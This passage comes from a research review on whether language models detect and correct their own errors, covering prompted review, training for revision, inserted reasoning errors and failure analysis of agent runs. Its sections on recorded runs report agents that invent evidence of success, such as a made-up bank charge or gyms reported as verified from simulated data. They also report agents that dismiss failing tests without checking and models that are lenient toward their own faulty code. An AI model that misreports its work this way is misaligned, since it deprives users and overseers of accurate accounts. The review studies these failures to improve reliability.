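| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Because review used the answer key, it could never turn a right answer wrong, so b was zero by design and every successful repair raised accuracy. On the multiple-choice test, the model hardly needed to reason. CommonSenseQA offers five options, so guessing blindly among the untried options would have raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8 to about 88 percent in two rounds, close to the 89.7 percent it reached.

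Without the answer key, the models had to decide for themselves which answers to change, and they changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in CommonSenseQA look plausible, so asking a model to find problems with its answer can push it toward one of them. They tried three wordings of the request on GPT-4-Turbo, and none raised its score above what its first answers had earned. GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per test, so its drop in maths amounts to 13 questions, but Llama 2's maths score fell much further, from 62.0 to 36.5 percent.

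Two other comparisons were also unequal. Du and colleagues reported gains from having several copies of a model debate an answer, but the debate used more responses than the majority vote among independent answers they compared it with. When Huang and colleagues allowed each method nine responses, debate scored 83.0 percent on school maths and voting scored 88.2. In one of the Self-Refine tests, the model had to write a passage containing 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt didn't clearly say that it had to use them all. Stating this at the start raised coverage from 53.0 to 81.8 percent, and having the model review and revise those drafts lowered it to 75.1.

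### Finding the mistake and fixing it

Huang and colleagues' results did not show which part of recovery was failing. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested finding errors and correcting them separately. It used 2,186 worked solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or keeping track of objects that people swap. For four of the five kinds, at least three people marked the first wrong step in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly. Models did much worse, and GPT-4, the best of the five tested, gave the right location (or correctly said that there was no mistake) in 52.9 percent of cases. Asking about each step separately found more mistakes but also produced more false alarms on solutions without mistakes.

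For the repair test, the researchers told the software where the first mistake was. The software deleted that step and everything after it, then had PaLM 2 write a different step and continue from there. This corrected 18 to 44 percent of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle. Restarting from a random step corrected 5 to 22 percent, so knowing the location accounted for much of the gain.

On the object-tracking puzzle, PaLM 2's repairs corrected 43.9 percent of wrong answers but also made 6.7 percent of right answers wrong. Tyen and colleagues calculate that repairs at these rates would raise an accuracy of 50 percent to 68.6 percent but lower an accuracy of 99 percent to 92.8 percent. The formula above gives a break-even initial accuracy of about 87 percent. This figure is rough because the 6.7 percent rate comes from only 45 right answers, three of which became wrong.

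Tyen and colleagues' method also removed the wrong step from the context. Cheng and colleagues told models that a draft was wrong but left it in the context, and this mostly failed to remove contextual drag. The models in Tyen and colleagues' test may therefore have done well partly because they could no longer read the mistake. If so, the result shows that a model can redo a step, but not that it can repair one.

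Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found no major study in which prompting alone let a model correct itself on general tasks under fair conditions. Models had trouble producing reliable feedback on their own answers, although they could use such feedback when it was given to them. Prompting alone did work on tasks where checking is much easier than answering, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately. Correction also worked when models had reliable outside information or had been trained on large sets of examples, often more than 100,000.

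These findings all concern models that answered without the long reasoning that is now usual. Later experiments test whether newer models have the ability these models lacked, and whether it depends on who appears to have made the mistake.

### When the error is the model's own

Like the snowballing tests, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates ignorance from a failure to use knowledge. It places the same wrong answer or working either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then has to continue. A model that corrects the error only in the user's message must have the knowledge to correct it in its own reply.

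Tsui tested 14 open models without reasoning training on questions that ranged from trivial ones, such as which letter follows A, to hard maths problems with real model errors. A third condition added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own text.

| Questions | Right when the error is the user's | Right when the error is the model's | Right when "Wait" follows the model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
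| Trivial | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School maths | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui defines the blind spot as the proportion by which a model's success rate falls when the error moves into its own text. The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent. Adding "Wait" reduced it by 89.3 percent without giving any information about the question, so the models could usually find the mistake when prompted to look. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, and sometimes did slightly better with their own errors. Their training data contain many words such as "wait" and "but", while more than half of the examples in ordinary instruction data contain no such words. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples that included corrections cut its blind spot by 76 percent.

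The 64.5 percent figure does not measure how many of its own errors a working agent would miss. Tsui also collected mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them to the same models as the user's mistakes. The models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 percent, so most of these mistakes may have been too hard for them to correct. The design also changes where the error appears as well as who made it. The model starts a new reply after an error in the user's message, while an error in its own text often comes where the reply could naturally end. An agent's mistake from step 2 differs from both because it is in one of the agent's own earlier turns and a new turn follows it.

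In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, write fixes for bugs in real software and rate from 0 to 10 how likely each fix was to be correct. The models gave the rating in the same reply, in the next turn, or in a new conversation where the fix appeared in the user's message. Tests then showed which fixes worked.

When models rated their own fixes in a new conversation, the ratings separated working from failing fixes almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working fix is rated higher than a randomly chosen failing one, counting ties as half. It fell to 0.92 when the model rated its fix in the next turn and to 0.89 when it did so in the same reply. In those two cases, the models were mainly more lenient toward failing code, which is the code an agent most needs to be warned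 about.

Merely telling a model that it had written the code made little difference to the bias, which came from the code's position in the conversation and was strongest when the model really had just written it. Khullar and colleagues therefore warn that testing a model on a fixed set of other people's mistakes will overstate how well it monitors itself. More reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. This seems to conflict with Tsui's result for reasoning models, but Tsui's models had to reach a right answer after an error, while Khullar and colleagues' had to judge work they had already finished.

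### Training a model to revise

A developer can try to teach a model self-correction by training it on examples of wrong answers followed by right ones. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found that this worked poorly for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 competition maths problems. When they trained the model only on its successful corrections, it changed too many answers, turning right answers into wrong ones on 19.6 percent of all problems. When they trained it on wrong answers paired with right ones and added examples of right answers left alone, it no longer turned any right answers into wrong ones, but it didn't correct any wrong answers either.

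They identify two causes. The first is that the examples contain mistakes the model made before training, while the trained model makes different ones, which is the mismatch DAgger addresses. The second is that a model can score just as well in training by giving its best answer first and then repeating it, so training doesn't favor learning to revise.

SCoRe uses reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. The first stage rewards a good second answer while keeping the first close to what the original model would have written, which pushes the model to make the two answers different. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus proportional to the second score minus the first. This bonus is positive when the model turns a wrong answer into a right one and negative when it turns a right answer into a wrong one.

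| Gemini 1.5 Flash | First answer | After review | Fixed, share of all problems | Broken, share of all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Original, with Self-Refine prompts | 52.8% | 51.8% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| Trained with SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

After training, the net effect of review improved by 15.6 points, from a loss of 11.2 to a gain of 4.4. Almost all of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems fixed rose by only 1.2 points, and the trained model still left about 85 percent of its wrong answers wrong. The untrained model's loss was also unusually large because the review prompt stated that the solution might contain an error. With the Self-Refine prompts, the untrained model lost only one point, which would make the improvement 5.4 points.

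Results were better for programming. On a set of short coding problems, a trained Gemini 1.0 Pro reviewed its own solutions, correcting wrong ones on 15.2 percent of all problems and breaking correct ones on 3.0 percent, compared with 7.9 and 4.9 percent before training. Kumar and colleagues also tested a version trained on paired examples, without reinforcement learning. It was much better than the original at repairing another model's programs (59.8 percent against 47.3), but this skill did not carry over to its own programs, where reviewing lowered its score by 1.8 points.

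### Errors inserted into the reasoning

Reasoning models now do much of their checking before they give any answer. To test this, researchers insert text into a model's private reasoning and let the model continue from there. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests four kinds of inserted text: empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered question, and a wrong solution to the right question. The researchers used five open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. They also asked each model directly whether the inserted text was helpful.

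The larger models recognised reasoning about an unrelated question almost every time, but they usually followed it when the same text appeared in their own reasoning. Accuracy then fell by as much as 92 percent of its original value. When the text was a wrong solution to the right question, the models failed both to recognise the error and to avoid following it. They were much worse at judging such a solution than at solving the problem from scratch.

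Yang and colleagues read 30 cases in which the 70-billion-parameter model failed after a short piece of irrelevant reasoning was inserted. The model continued with the wrong topic in 28 of them. In 29 it stopped to re-examine its work, but it checked only details within that line of thought and never went back to the question. The number of times a model writes "wait" is therefore a poor measure of whether it recovers. Instructing models to look for mistakes changed accuracy by between -5 and +2 points. Adding "But wait, let me think again" right after the inserted text raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points when that text was a wrong solution or full-length reasoning about an altered question, but the models still reached at most about half their normal accuracy.

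These wrong solutions included a final answer, which makes them a severe test. *The Last Word Often Wins* found that a small model often adopted a wrong final answer planted after correct steps. In the reverse test, where the steps were corrupted but the last line gave the right answer, two small models were right 95 and 99 percent of the time. Some apparent failures to find a mistake may therefore come from copying the stated answer.

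Smaller disturbances do less damage, at least to larger models. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) inserted five kinds of flaw into the reasoning of 13 models. Arithmetic errors reduced the smallest models' accuracy by 50 to 60 percent, but larger models lost considerably less. Unit-conversion errors still harmed mid-sized models, while superfluous steps had little effect. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) disturbed models' own reasoning at fixed points and found that even a change of writing style, which introduces no error, could impair recovery. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cites evidence that early disturbances do more harm than late ones.

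A model can also reach the right answer without explicitly correcting its error. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models from the DeepSeek-R1 family answered 55 to 78 percent of school maths problems correctly while a planted error stayed in their reasoning. They explicitly corrected the error in fewer than 6 percent. This counts as success on a single question, but in an agent the error may still cause a mistake later, because another step can reuse the wrong figure if the software keeps the reasoning in the context.

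A model's own errors are more realistic test material than planted text, though less convenient. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) cuts off a model's wrong solution after 10, 20 and up to 90 percent of its length, and generates 32 continuations from each point. The resulting curve shows how recovery declines as more of the wrong solution is kept. The paper also trains models to continue from these partial wrong solutions, and reports that they recover better from early mistakes.

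### What review achieves in newer models

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic review experiment with more recent models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, again without outside information. One task was SAT, in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that a logical formula comes out true. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires putting the values into the formula. They also used BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems.

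| Model and test | First answer | After review | Fixed, share of all questions | Broken, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 93.6% | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SAT | 97.0% | 100% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH open answers | 80.9% | 82.3% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2% | 35.4% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

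Averaged over the models, review helped on every test, a clear change from 2023. It helped most where the model could easily check an answer. Across the individual BBEH tasks, the gain had a rank correlation of 0.65 with ratings of how easy the answers were to verify, though other language models supplied those ratings.

Before review, about 81 of every 100 open BBEH answers from Gemini 3 Pro were right, close to the 80 in the earlier example. Review fixed about two of the 19 wrong answers and broke fewer than one of the right ones. It didn't do the damage that Huang and colleagues saw, but about nine out of ten wrong answers survived. Some of those questions were presumably too hard for the model on any number of tries, so the survival rate alone doesn't measure how much the model depends on its first answer.

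On Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 27 percent of its right answers to wrong ones but still gained one point overall, as might happen if it were partly guessing each time. Stav and colleagues also don't compare review with a majority vote that uses the same amount of computation, the comparison that had overturned earlier claims about the benefits of debate. Their figures show that a second pass can help, but not that it is the best use of the extra computation.

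### Feedback that does not share the error

When a model reviews its work alone, it uses only information it already had or generated itself. If it misunderstood the task, it will probably misunderstand it the same way when checking. External feedback can expose the error by adding a fact that the error didn't affect. For example, the bank payment is 90 more than the invoice agent's total, and the payment amount doesn't depend on the agent's notes.

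Feedback from outside the agent must also provide evidence, which the question "Are you sure?" in the FlipFlop experiment did not. Reopening invoice 2 helps if the agent misread a clear scan, but much less if the scan is blurred. A test that a coding agent writes for its own program may pass because both rest on the same misreading of the request.

Reliable feedback also helps the agent avoid changing right answers. If a test fails only when an answer is wrong, the agent can leave its 80 right answers alone, so fixing 30 percent of the other 20 gives 86 right instead of 81. The answer key gave the same advantage in the early papers. Agents in real use don't have an answer key, but they can have a good set of tests, which shows that something is wrong and often roughly where. Detecting and locating errors have been the hardest parts of recovery for models.

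Tests for code are the clearest example of an outside source that can reveal an agent's errors, provided that they cover what the user wants. Kamoi and colleagues also list games, factual questions that a web search can settle, and proof assistants, which are programs that check formal proofs line by line. Some answers, such as an expression that must equal 24, are simple enough to check without an outside source.

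Much other work has no comparable check. No program can establish that a summary has kept the important points or that a plan suits the client, and by the time events reveal a bad forecast, the agent has already built on it. Many tasks can be checked only in part. The invoice agent can find out that its total is wrong by comparing it with the payment, but the comparison doesn't show which invoice it misread. If two misreadings cancel out, the total will match the payment and the agent will detect neither.

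## Tracing errors through recorded runs

The invoice agent makes a mistake on invoice 2, then reads eight more invoices before it compares its total with the payment. Most laboratory tests of self-correction ask a model to review an answer it has just given, so they don't cover this interval. Recordings of real runs show what an agent does between making a mistake and having a reason to suspect one. They are harder to interpret than experiments because nobody planted the errors, so someone has to decide afterwards which step caused the failure.

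### Marking a failed run

Researchers usually start from the failure and work backwards to find three points. The decisive error is the one that, in hindsight, caused the run to fail. Lock-in is the point after which the agent never recovered. The first visible sign is the first output that shows something is wrong, such as an error message or a failed test.

Suppose an agent misreads invoice 2 at step 2. At step 5 it writes "invoices 1 to 5 checked" in its notes, and it never opens those invoices again. At step 11 the total doesn't match the payment, so the agent invents a bank charge to explain the difference and reports success. The decisive error is at step 2, lock-in is at step 5, and the first visible sign is at step 11. The agent could still have reopened invoice 2 at step 11, so lock-in only describes what happened in this run. Another attempt from the same point might have gone better.

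Long runs often contain several mistakes, which makes it easy to blame the wrong one. For *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) therefore had annotators read each failed run from the start and mark every failure, including those the agent later repaired, before picking the earliest one from which it never recovered. The annotators marked 295 failures in 44 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which several agents share web and file tasks. That is almost seven per run. The older Who&When dataset attributes the failure of one of these runs to a step that the agents got past by switching from a web-browsing agent to a file-reading one. The error that ended the run came later, when an agent relied on a file it had made up.

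### When coding agents go wrong

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, marked all three points in a set of coding runs. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench, which scores command-line tasks by testing the final state of the machine. Seven models attempted them in three agent frameworks, the programs that call a model in a loop. After incomplete runs were dropped, 1,794 runs on 89 tasks remained, of which 610 succeeded and 1,184 failed.

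Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two annotators then read each failed run and decided the final labels. The annotators agreed closely on the timings, with a weighted kappa of at least 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But they seem to have worked from the same draft, which may have increased their agreement.

The models date from 2025 and include GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No combination of model and framework passed more than 45 percent of the tasks. Today's agents would fail less often, so the order of events is more likely to hold for them than the rates are.

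The median failed run lasted 27 steps, with the median decisive error at step 7 and the median lock-in at about step 12. Among failed runs with any visible sign, the median first sign came at about step 16. The median window for repairing a decisive error was only one step, even though the medians for decisive error and lock-in are about five steps apart. In 39 percent of failed runs, lock-in came at the decisive error itself, while in 239 runs (20 percent) the error stayed repairable for more than ten steps.

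Early errors were hard to spot even for an outside observer. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening parts of 600 runs, without the outcomes, and had it judge whether each run had already locked in. Its positive judgments were correct 82 percent of the time, but it identified only 18.2 percent of the locked-in cases when given only the task name, and 28.8 percent when also given the main requirements. It flagged fewer than 9 percent of failures before lock-in.

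### Acting on a false premise

The most common decisive error, at 30.7 percent, was a false premise, in which the agent acted on an assumption about the task or the machine without checking it. Missing knowledge accounted for 24.0 percent and neglect of a stated requirement for 14.9 percent. In about 58 percent of failed runs, the agent had the information it needed to avoid the decisive error or could easily have obtained it.

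In one of these runs, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing repository, a directory whose history the program Git keeps. At step 2 it ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The move failed without printing anything. Since a successful change of directory doesn't print anything either, GPT-5 assumed that it was in the right place. (Judging by the command, the search probably found no repository, in which case the shell simply stays where it is.)

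At step 6 GPT-5 tried to set up a branch, again saw no output and started on the site. Zhao and colleagues place lock-in at this step because GPT-5 never questioned its location again. It then wrote every page of the site in the wrong directory. No step produced an error message until step 23, when it asked Git to record the files and learned that it was not in a repository. Most of these steps would have been right if the agent had been where it thought it was, so checking each step against the one before would have found nothing wrong.

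In another run, Gemini 2.5 Pro acted on a false premise even though the output on its screen contradicted it. It had to create a shared directory and saw the message "sudo: not found", which means only that sudo, a program for running commands with administrator rights, is not installed. Gemini concluded that it lacked permission and created the directory somewhere else. But it had joined two commands so that the second would run only if the first succeeded, and the message came from the second. The first command had therefore succeeded, and the original directory must already have existed.

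### Responding to warnings

Zhao and colleagues found that in 71 percent of successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, while failed attempts to recover lasted a median of 12.

Successful and failed runs were about equally likely to contain a visible error signal (74 and 72 percent), but the agent responded to at least one signal while recovery was still possible in 92 percent of successful runs, compared with 37 percent of failed runs. This gap probably overstates the difference in how attentive the agents were. A successful run never locks in, so the agent has the whole run in which to respond. In a failed run, only responses before lock-in count, and the median first sign of error came after the median lock-in, so some failed runs may have had no warning while the agent could still recover.

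Few agents stopped soon after lock-in. The researchers sorted the failed runs by what the agent mainly did from then on.

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that cannot change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
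| Claims success on invented evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents that repaired the wrong problem had noticed that something was wrong but not found the cause, and they used more steps than any other group. Invented evidence of success appeared in 26 percent of failed runs, including runs where it was not the main behaviour. In 84 percent of cases the invention began at or after lock-in, so it was usually a result of the failure, not its cause. This behaviour resembles snowballing, although nobody asked the models in a fresh session whether they recognised the claims as false.

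### Does the marked step matter?

Someone who knows a run failed can easily blame a step that only looks bad. A better test is to go back to that step, change it and let the agent continue.

Wang, Xie and Huo (2026), in *TrajAudit*, define the earliest decisive error as the first step where replacing it, and leaving everything before it unchanged, would turn failure into success. Taken literally, this would often pick out step 1, since a good enough first step could rescue almost any run. Their annotators therefore marked a step only if the agent had settled on a flawed direction there. After 102 failed coding runs had been labelled, the researchers took 30 at random, corrected the marked step in each and let the agent continue. All 30 succeeded. This is strong evidence that the corrected steps mattered, but the researchers did not also restart the agent from the same points without a correction,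 so they could not tell whether some of the runs would have succeeded on a second try anyway.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) simulated the back office of an online shop and collected 62 failures from which agents rarely recovered when restarted. A second model read each failed run and replaced one action, after which the original agent continued five times. As a control, the agent also continued five times from the same point with the original action left in. Replacements by Grok 4.7, the highest-scoring of 13 models in this role, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the control. Changing a single action was therefore often enough to save the run, though Canale and Soulis point out that the changed action need not be the original mistake.

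Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured how much each step costs. Let V_t be the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from the end of step t with the steps it has left. The loss at step t is then

V_(t-1) - V_t

The losses in a failed run add up to the starting value V_0, the agent's original chance of success, because the intermediate values cancel and the final value is zero. The losses therefore divide that chance among the steps. Suppose the invoice agent starts with a 60 percent chance. Misreading invoice 2 lowers it to 35 percent, writing that the first five invoices are checked lowers it to 5 percent, and inventing the bank charge lowers it to zero. The losses are 25, 30 and 5 percentage points, so the note lowered the chance of success slightly more than the misreading did.

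Shen and colleagues studied 47 runs in which Qwen3.6-27B failed to fix a real software bug. To estimate V, they restarted the agent from many points in each run, about 331 times per run on average. They also asked four OpenAI models to mark the first mistake in each run. At 64 of the 95 marked steps they tested, the measured chance of success did not fall. Only 7 of the models' 188 answers identified the step where the chance fell most. A human annotator did somewhat better, but the chance still did not fall at 5 of the 10 steps tested.

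A step can cause a failure without lowering V. If the agent misreads the same blurred scan every time, its chance of success is already low before it opens invoice 2, and misreading the scan again doesn't lower it further. Correcting the figure would still rescue the run, which may partly explain why all 30 corrections in *TrajAudit* worked. The estimates are also rough: with 16 restarts on each side of a step, they would miss a real fall from 50 to 40 percent about a third of the time, showing no fall at all. Even so, the results are a reason to treat a label such as "step 7" as the place where an informed reader puts the mistake, not as a measurement of when the agent lost its chance of success.

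### Evidence that agents left unused

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines 95 failed multi-agent runs, mostly attempts to answer questions, and identifies the earliest fault that led to each failure. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run's length later.

In 72 percent of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the failure, but in 88 percent of those runs no agent acted on it. In 41 runs, no agent mentioned the evidence. In another 19, an agent acknowledged it and continued as before. One verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

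In 34 runs the agent responded to the error, usually with a new plan or another try, but no response fully removed the wrong belief or value. A new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief behind the old plan, so the same problem came back in another form. The sample understates how often agents fully remove errors, because it contains only failed runs and doing so would often have saved the run.

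A Claude model annotated the runs, and the paper gives no figures for its agreement with human annotators using the same method. The paper does compare 88 of Claude's labels with the decisive steps that people had marked for Who&When. The two were at most one step apart in 59 percent of runs. Claude's label was later in 11 runs and earlier in 37, usually because the wrong assumption was already in the plan. The paper's judgments about which controls would have reached the errors remain untested.

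In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When, the failure ended with the model provider's content filter blocking the coordinating agent, rather than with an agent's mistake. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written, so a reader working backwards from that answer would not find its origin in any agent's output. In 21 of those 25, the dataset labels an agent other than the coordinator as responsible for the failure.

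### Errors in notes, memory and code

An agent that runs for thousands of steps can't keep the whole record in its context, so it relies on its own notes. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes an agent that used Gemini 2.5 Pro to play the video game Pokémon Blue. Every 100 turns, a summary replaced the agent's recent actions, and every 1,000 turns the software compressed the summaries again. The agent also kept a list of goals.

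In the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player gives him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes he wants tea, which does not exist in the original game. Gemini decided several times that it needed the tea and spent many hours looking for it. The report calls it "context poisoning" when false information has reached many parts of the context, such as the goals and the summary, and notes that this can take a very long time to undo.

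A second copy of Gemini reviewed the play every 25 turns, but it read the same context, and some of the fixations came from its advice. Before another run, the developers told the model to ignore what it knew about the game. That seems to have prevented several such errors, though the model may also have lost some useful knowledge. The episode shows that notes can preserve a false goal for hours, but the report gives no counts from which to estimate how often this happens.

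Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, measured how long such errors last. They placed one false statement at turn 3 of simulated 15-turn conversations and followed it for 12 turns. The software updated its memory after every turn. With Qwen2.5-7B, the false statement raised the share of replies containing the error by 58 percentage points on the next turn and by 4 points at the end.

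The error disappeared from ordinary replies faster than from memory. A direct question could sometimes still bring it out after it had stopped appearing in ordinary replies. Rewriting the memory summary gradually removed the error, but when the software instead stored each exchange as a separate entry, the error stayed in memory throughout.

The researchers also tested repairs. Restoring the correct memory removed 70.2 percent of the remaining effect, restoring the correct conversation removed 27.5 percent, and restoring both removed 98.3 percent. Clearing the context alone would therefore have left most of the effect in place. The researchers tested only small models. They also used only conversations in which the false statement had entered the memory, so the figures do not measure how often that happens.

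Errors persist in code in a similar way. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 73 software features, each built in 2 to 10 stages. At each stage, the agent extended its own earlier code. Hidden tests checked every stage, but the agents never saw the results. The agents passed 62.7 percent of first stages, but only 28.5 percent of the finished features worked as a whole.

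The agents passed the next stage's tests of new behaviour 70.2 percent of the time after passing a stage and 22.6 percent of the time after failing one. When agents are compared only with others at the same stage of the same task, the rates are 72.6 and 29.0 percent, so hard tasks don't explain most of the gap. The second pair corresponds to failure rates of k = 0.274 after a pass and c = 0.710 after a failure. These give a = 0.60, which is between high and complete dependence on the scale for human operators. Part of this dependence arises because weaker agents are more likely to fail both stages, which the comparison does not correct for.

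The value also includes inherited errors, so it does not measure self-conditioning. Defects from earlier stages contributed to 72.9 percent of the failures at later stages and were the only cause of 47.1 percent.

In 94.9 percent of the stages that followed a failed one, the agents showed no sign of knowing about the earlier error. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those, so detection was the main obstacle, although the errors they noticed may also have been the easiest to fix. Three models assigned these labels by majority vote, and a human reviewer agreed with 56 of the 60 labels checked.

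The agents' own tests were of little help to them. Of the 713 stages that came after a failed stage and ended with the agents' own tests passing, only 24.5 percent passed the hidden tests of new behaviour. Across all stages, 367 ended with one of the agent's own tests failing. In 321 of these, the agent dismissed the failure as unrelated to its changes or already present before them, but it had checked that explanation against the earlier code in only 23 of those 321.

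### How often is an early error harmless?

A collection of failed runs can't show how often an early mistake ruins a run. If 100 runs contain an early mistake and 20 fail because of it, the mistake is fatal one time in five. Someone who studies only the failures sees an early mistake behind all 20. Zhao and colleagues found that decisive errors occurred at a median of step 7, but this doesn't show how likely an error at step 7 is to ruin a run.

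The successful runs help set a rough upper limit on the share of errors that were decisive. About 433 of the 610 successful runs (71 percent) contained an error that the agent recovered from, and annotators marked one decisive error in each of the 1,184 failed runs. That makes at least 1,617 errors, so at most 73 percent were decisive. The true share must be lower if runs usually contain several errors. If every failed run had seven, as in the Magentic-One sample, the share would be below 14 percent.

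FEATUREARC follows every run to the end, whatever its outcome, and finds that recovery is much rarer. Of 525 runs with a failed stage, only 14 ended with a working feature. But these errors were all serious enough to fail a hidden test, so the count excludes harmless ones.

Failed runs alone can't show how often an error is harmless, and having a model look for mistakes in successful runs doesn't solve this problem. Shen and colleagues mixed ten successful runs in with the failures. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each reported a mistake in eight of the ten, while a human annotator reported a mistake in only one. Measuring drift within repeated runs of the same task avoids selecting only failures, but it doesn't show how often an individual error is harmless. Estimating that would require annotators to mark every error in both successful and failed runs without knowing how each run ended.

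## Separating dependence from task difficulty and run length

Errors can cluster in a run without causing each other. Suppose the invoice agent works through many batches of invoices. Half of the batches are clear scans, and it misreads 2 percent of the amounts in them. The other half are faint scans, and it misreads 20 percent. No misreading influences any other. Over all steps together, the error rate is 0.11. On the steps that come right after an error, it is

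(0.02 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.20) / (0.02 + 0.20) = 0.184

The rate is higher because ten out of every eleven errors happen in faint batches, so the step after an error very likely involves another faint scan. Taking k = 0.11 and c = 0.184 gives

a = (0.184 - 0.11) / (1 - 0.11) = 0.08

This is more than low dependence on the scale for human operators, even though no step has affected another. After two errors in a row the error rate is 0.198, so it seems to climb as errors accumulate, as it would with self-conditioning.

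Someone who only wants to forecast failures can use the 0.184 figure as it stands, because an error in this case does predict further errors, even though erasing the agent's notes would not prevent them.

### Removing the effects of difficulty and length

Researchers avoid this problem most reliably by planting the errors themselves, as in the controlled-history experiments. If they choose the batches at random, a planted mistake carries no information about the scans. In this example, the error rate on the next step would stay at 0.11, and the estimate of *a* would be zero.

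Recorded runs contain only natural errors, so the best way to separate dependence from task difficulty in them is to compare repeated runs of the same model on the same task. The apparent dependence disappears when each batch is examined separately, because the agent misreads 2 percent of amounts in a clear batch and 20 percent in a faint one, whether or not it got the previous amount wrong. Each run has to start in a fresh session so that nothing carries over from the last one. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) likewise treat tasks as independent only when each begins in a new session, and they note that agents whose memory or tool use links one result to the next need a different kind of model.

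Even runs of the same task can differ in ways that produce clusters of errors. If an agent misunderstands the instructions at step 1 in one run, it may then make five mistakes, all caused by the misunderstanding rather than by one another.

Run length needs a separate control because failure can make a run longer, since an agent in trouble often keeps trying. Later steps may also be harder. A fair comparison therefore takes runs at the same step number. Comparing runs at the same fraction of their length, such as a quarter of the way through, leaks each run's final length, which is unknown while the run is in progress. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) measured this leak in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, using a program that predicts failure from the opening of a coding run. The program scored 0.63 when given the first quarter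 of each run and 0.57 when given a fixed number of turns that covered about as much, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predicting from final length alone scored 0.61.

### Unusual tool calls in repeated runs

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, used repeated runs to look for errors that build on each other. The data came from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which agents use real software such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops. Twenty-two models attempted 108 tasks three times each. Of the 2,286 model-task pairs with all three runs, 286 always succeeded, 1,485 always failed and 515 had mixed outcomes. Lee studied the mixed pairs, where the difference between a successful run and a failed one can't be due to a difference in model or task.

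For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used, leaving out runs by models from the same family as the one under study. Lee then measured each run's overlap with this list as the number of tools in both divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.06 higher on average in successful runs than in failed runs of the same model on the same task. Adjusting for run length reduced the gap only to 0.053.

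Lee also looked at 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls. When an agent had just used a tool that wasn't on the list, the chance that its next call was also off the list rose by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1 percent. If off-list calls were errors, k would be 0.181, c would be 0.408 and a would be 0.28, about midway between moderate and high dependence.

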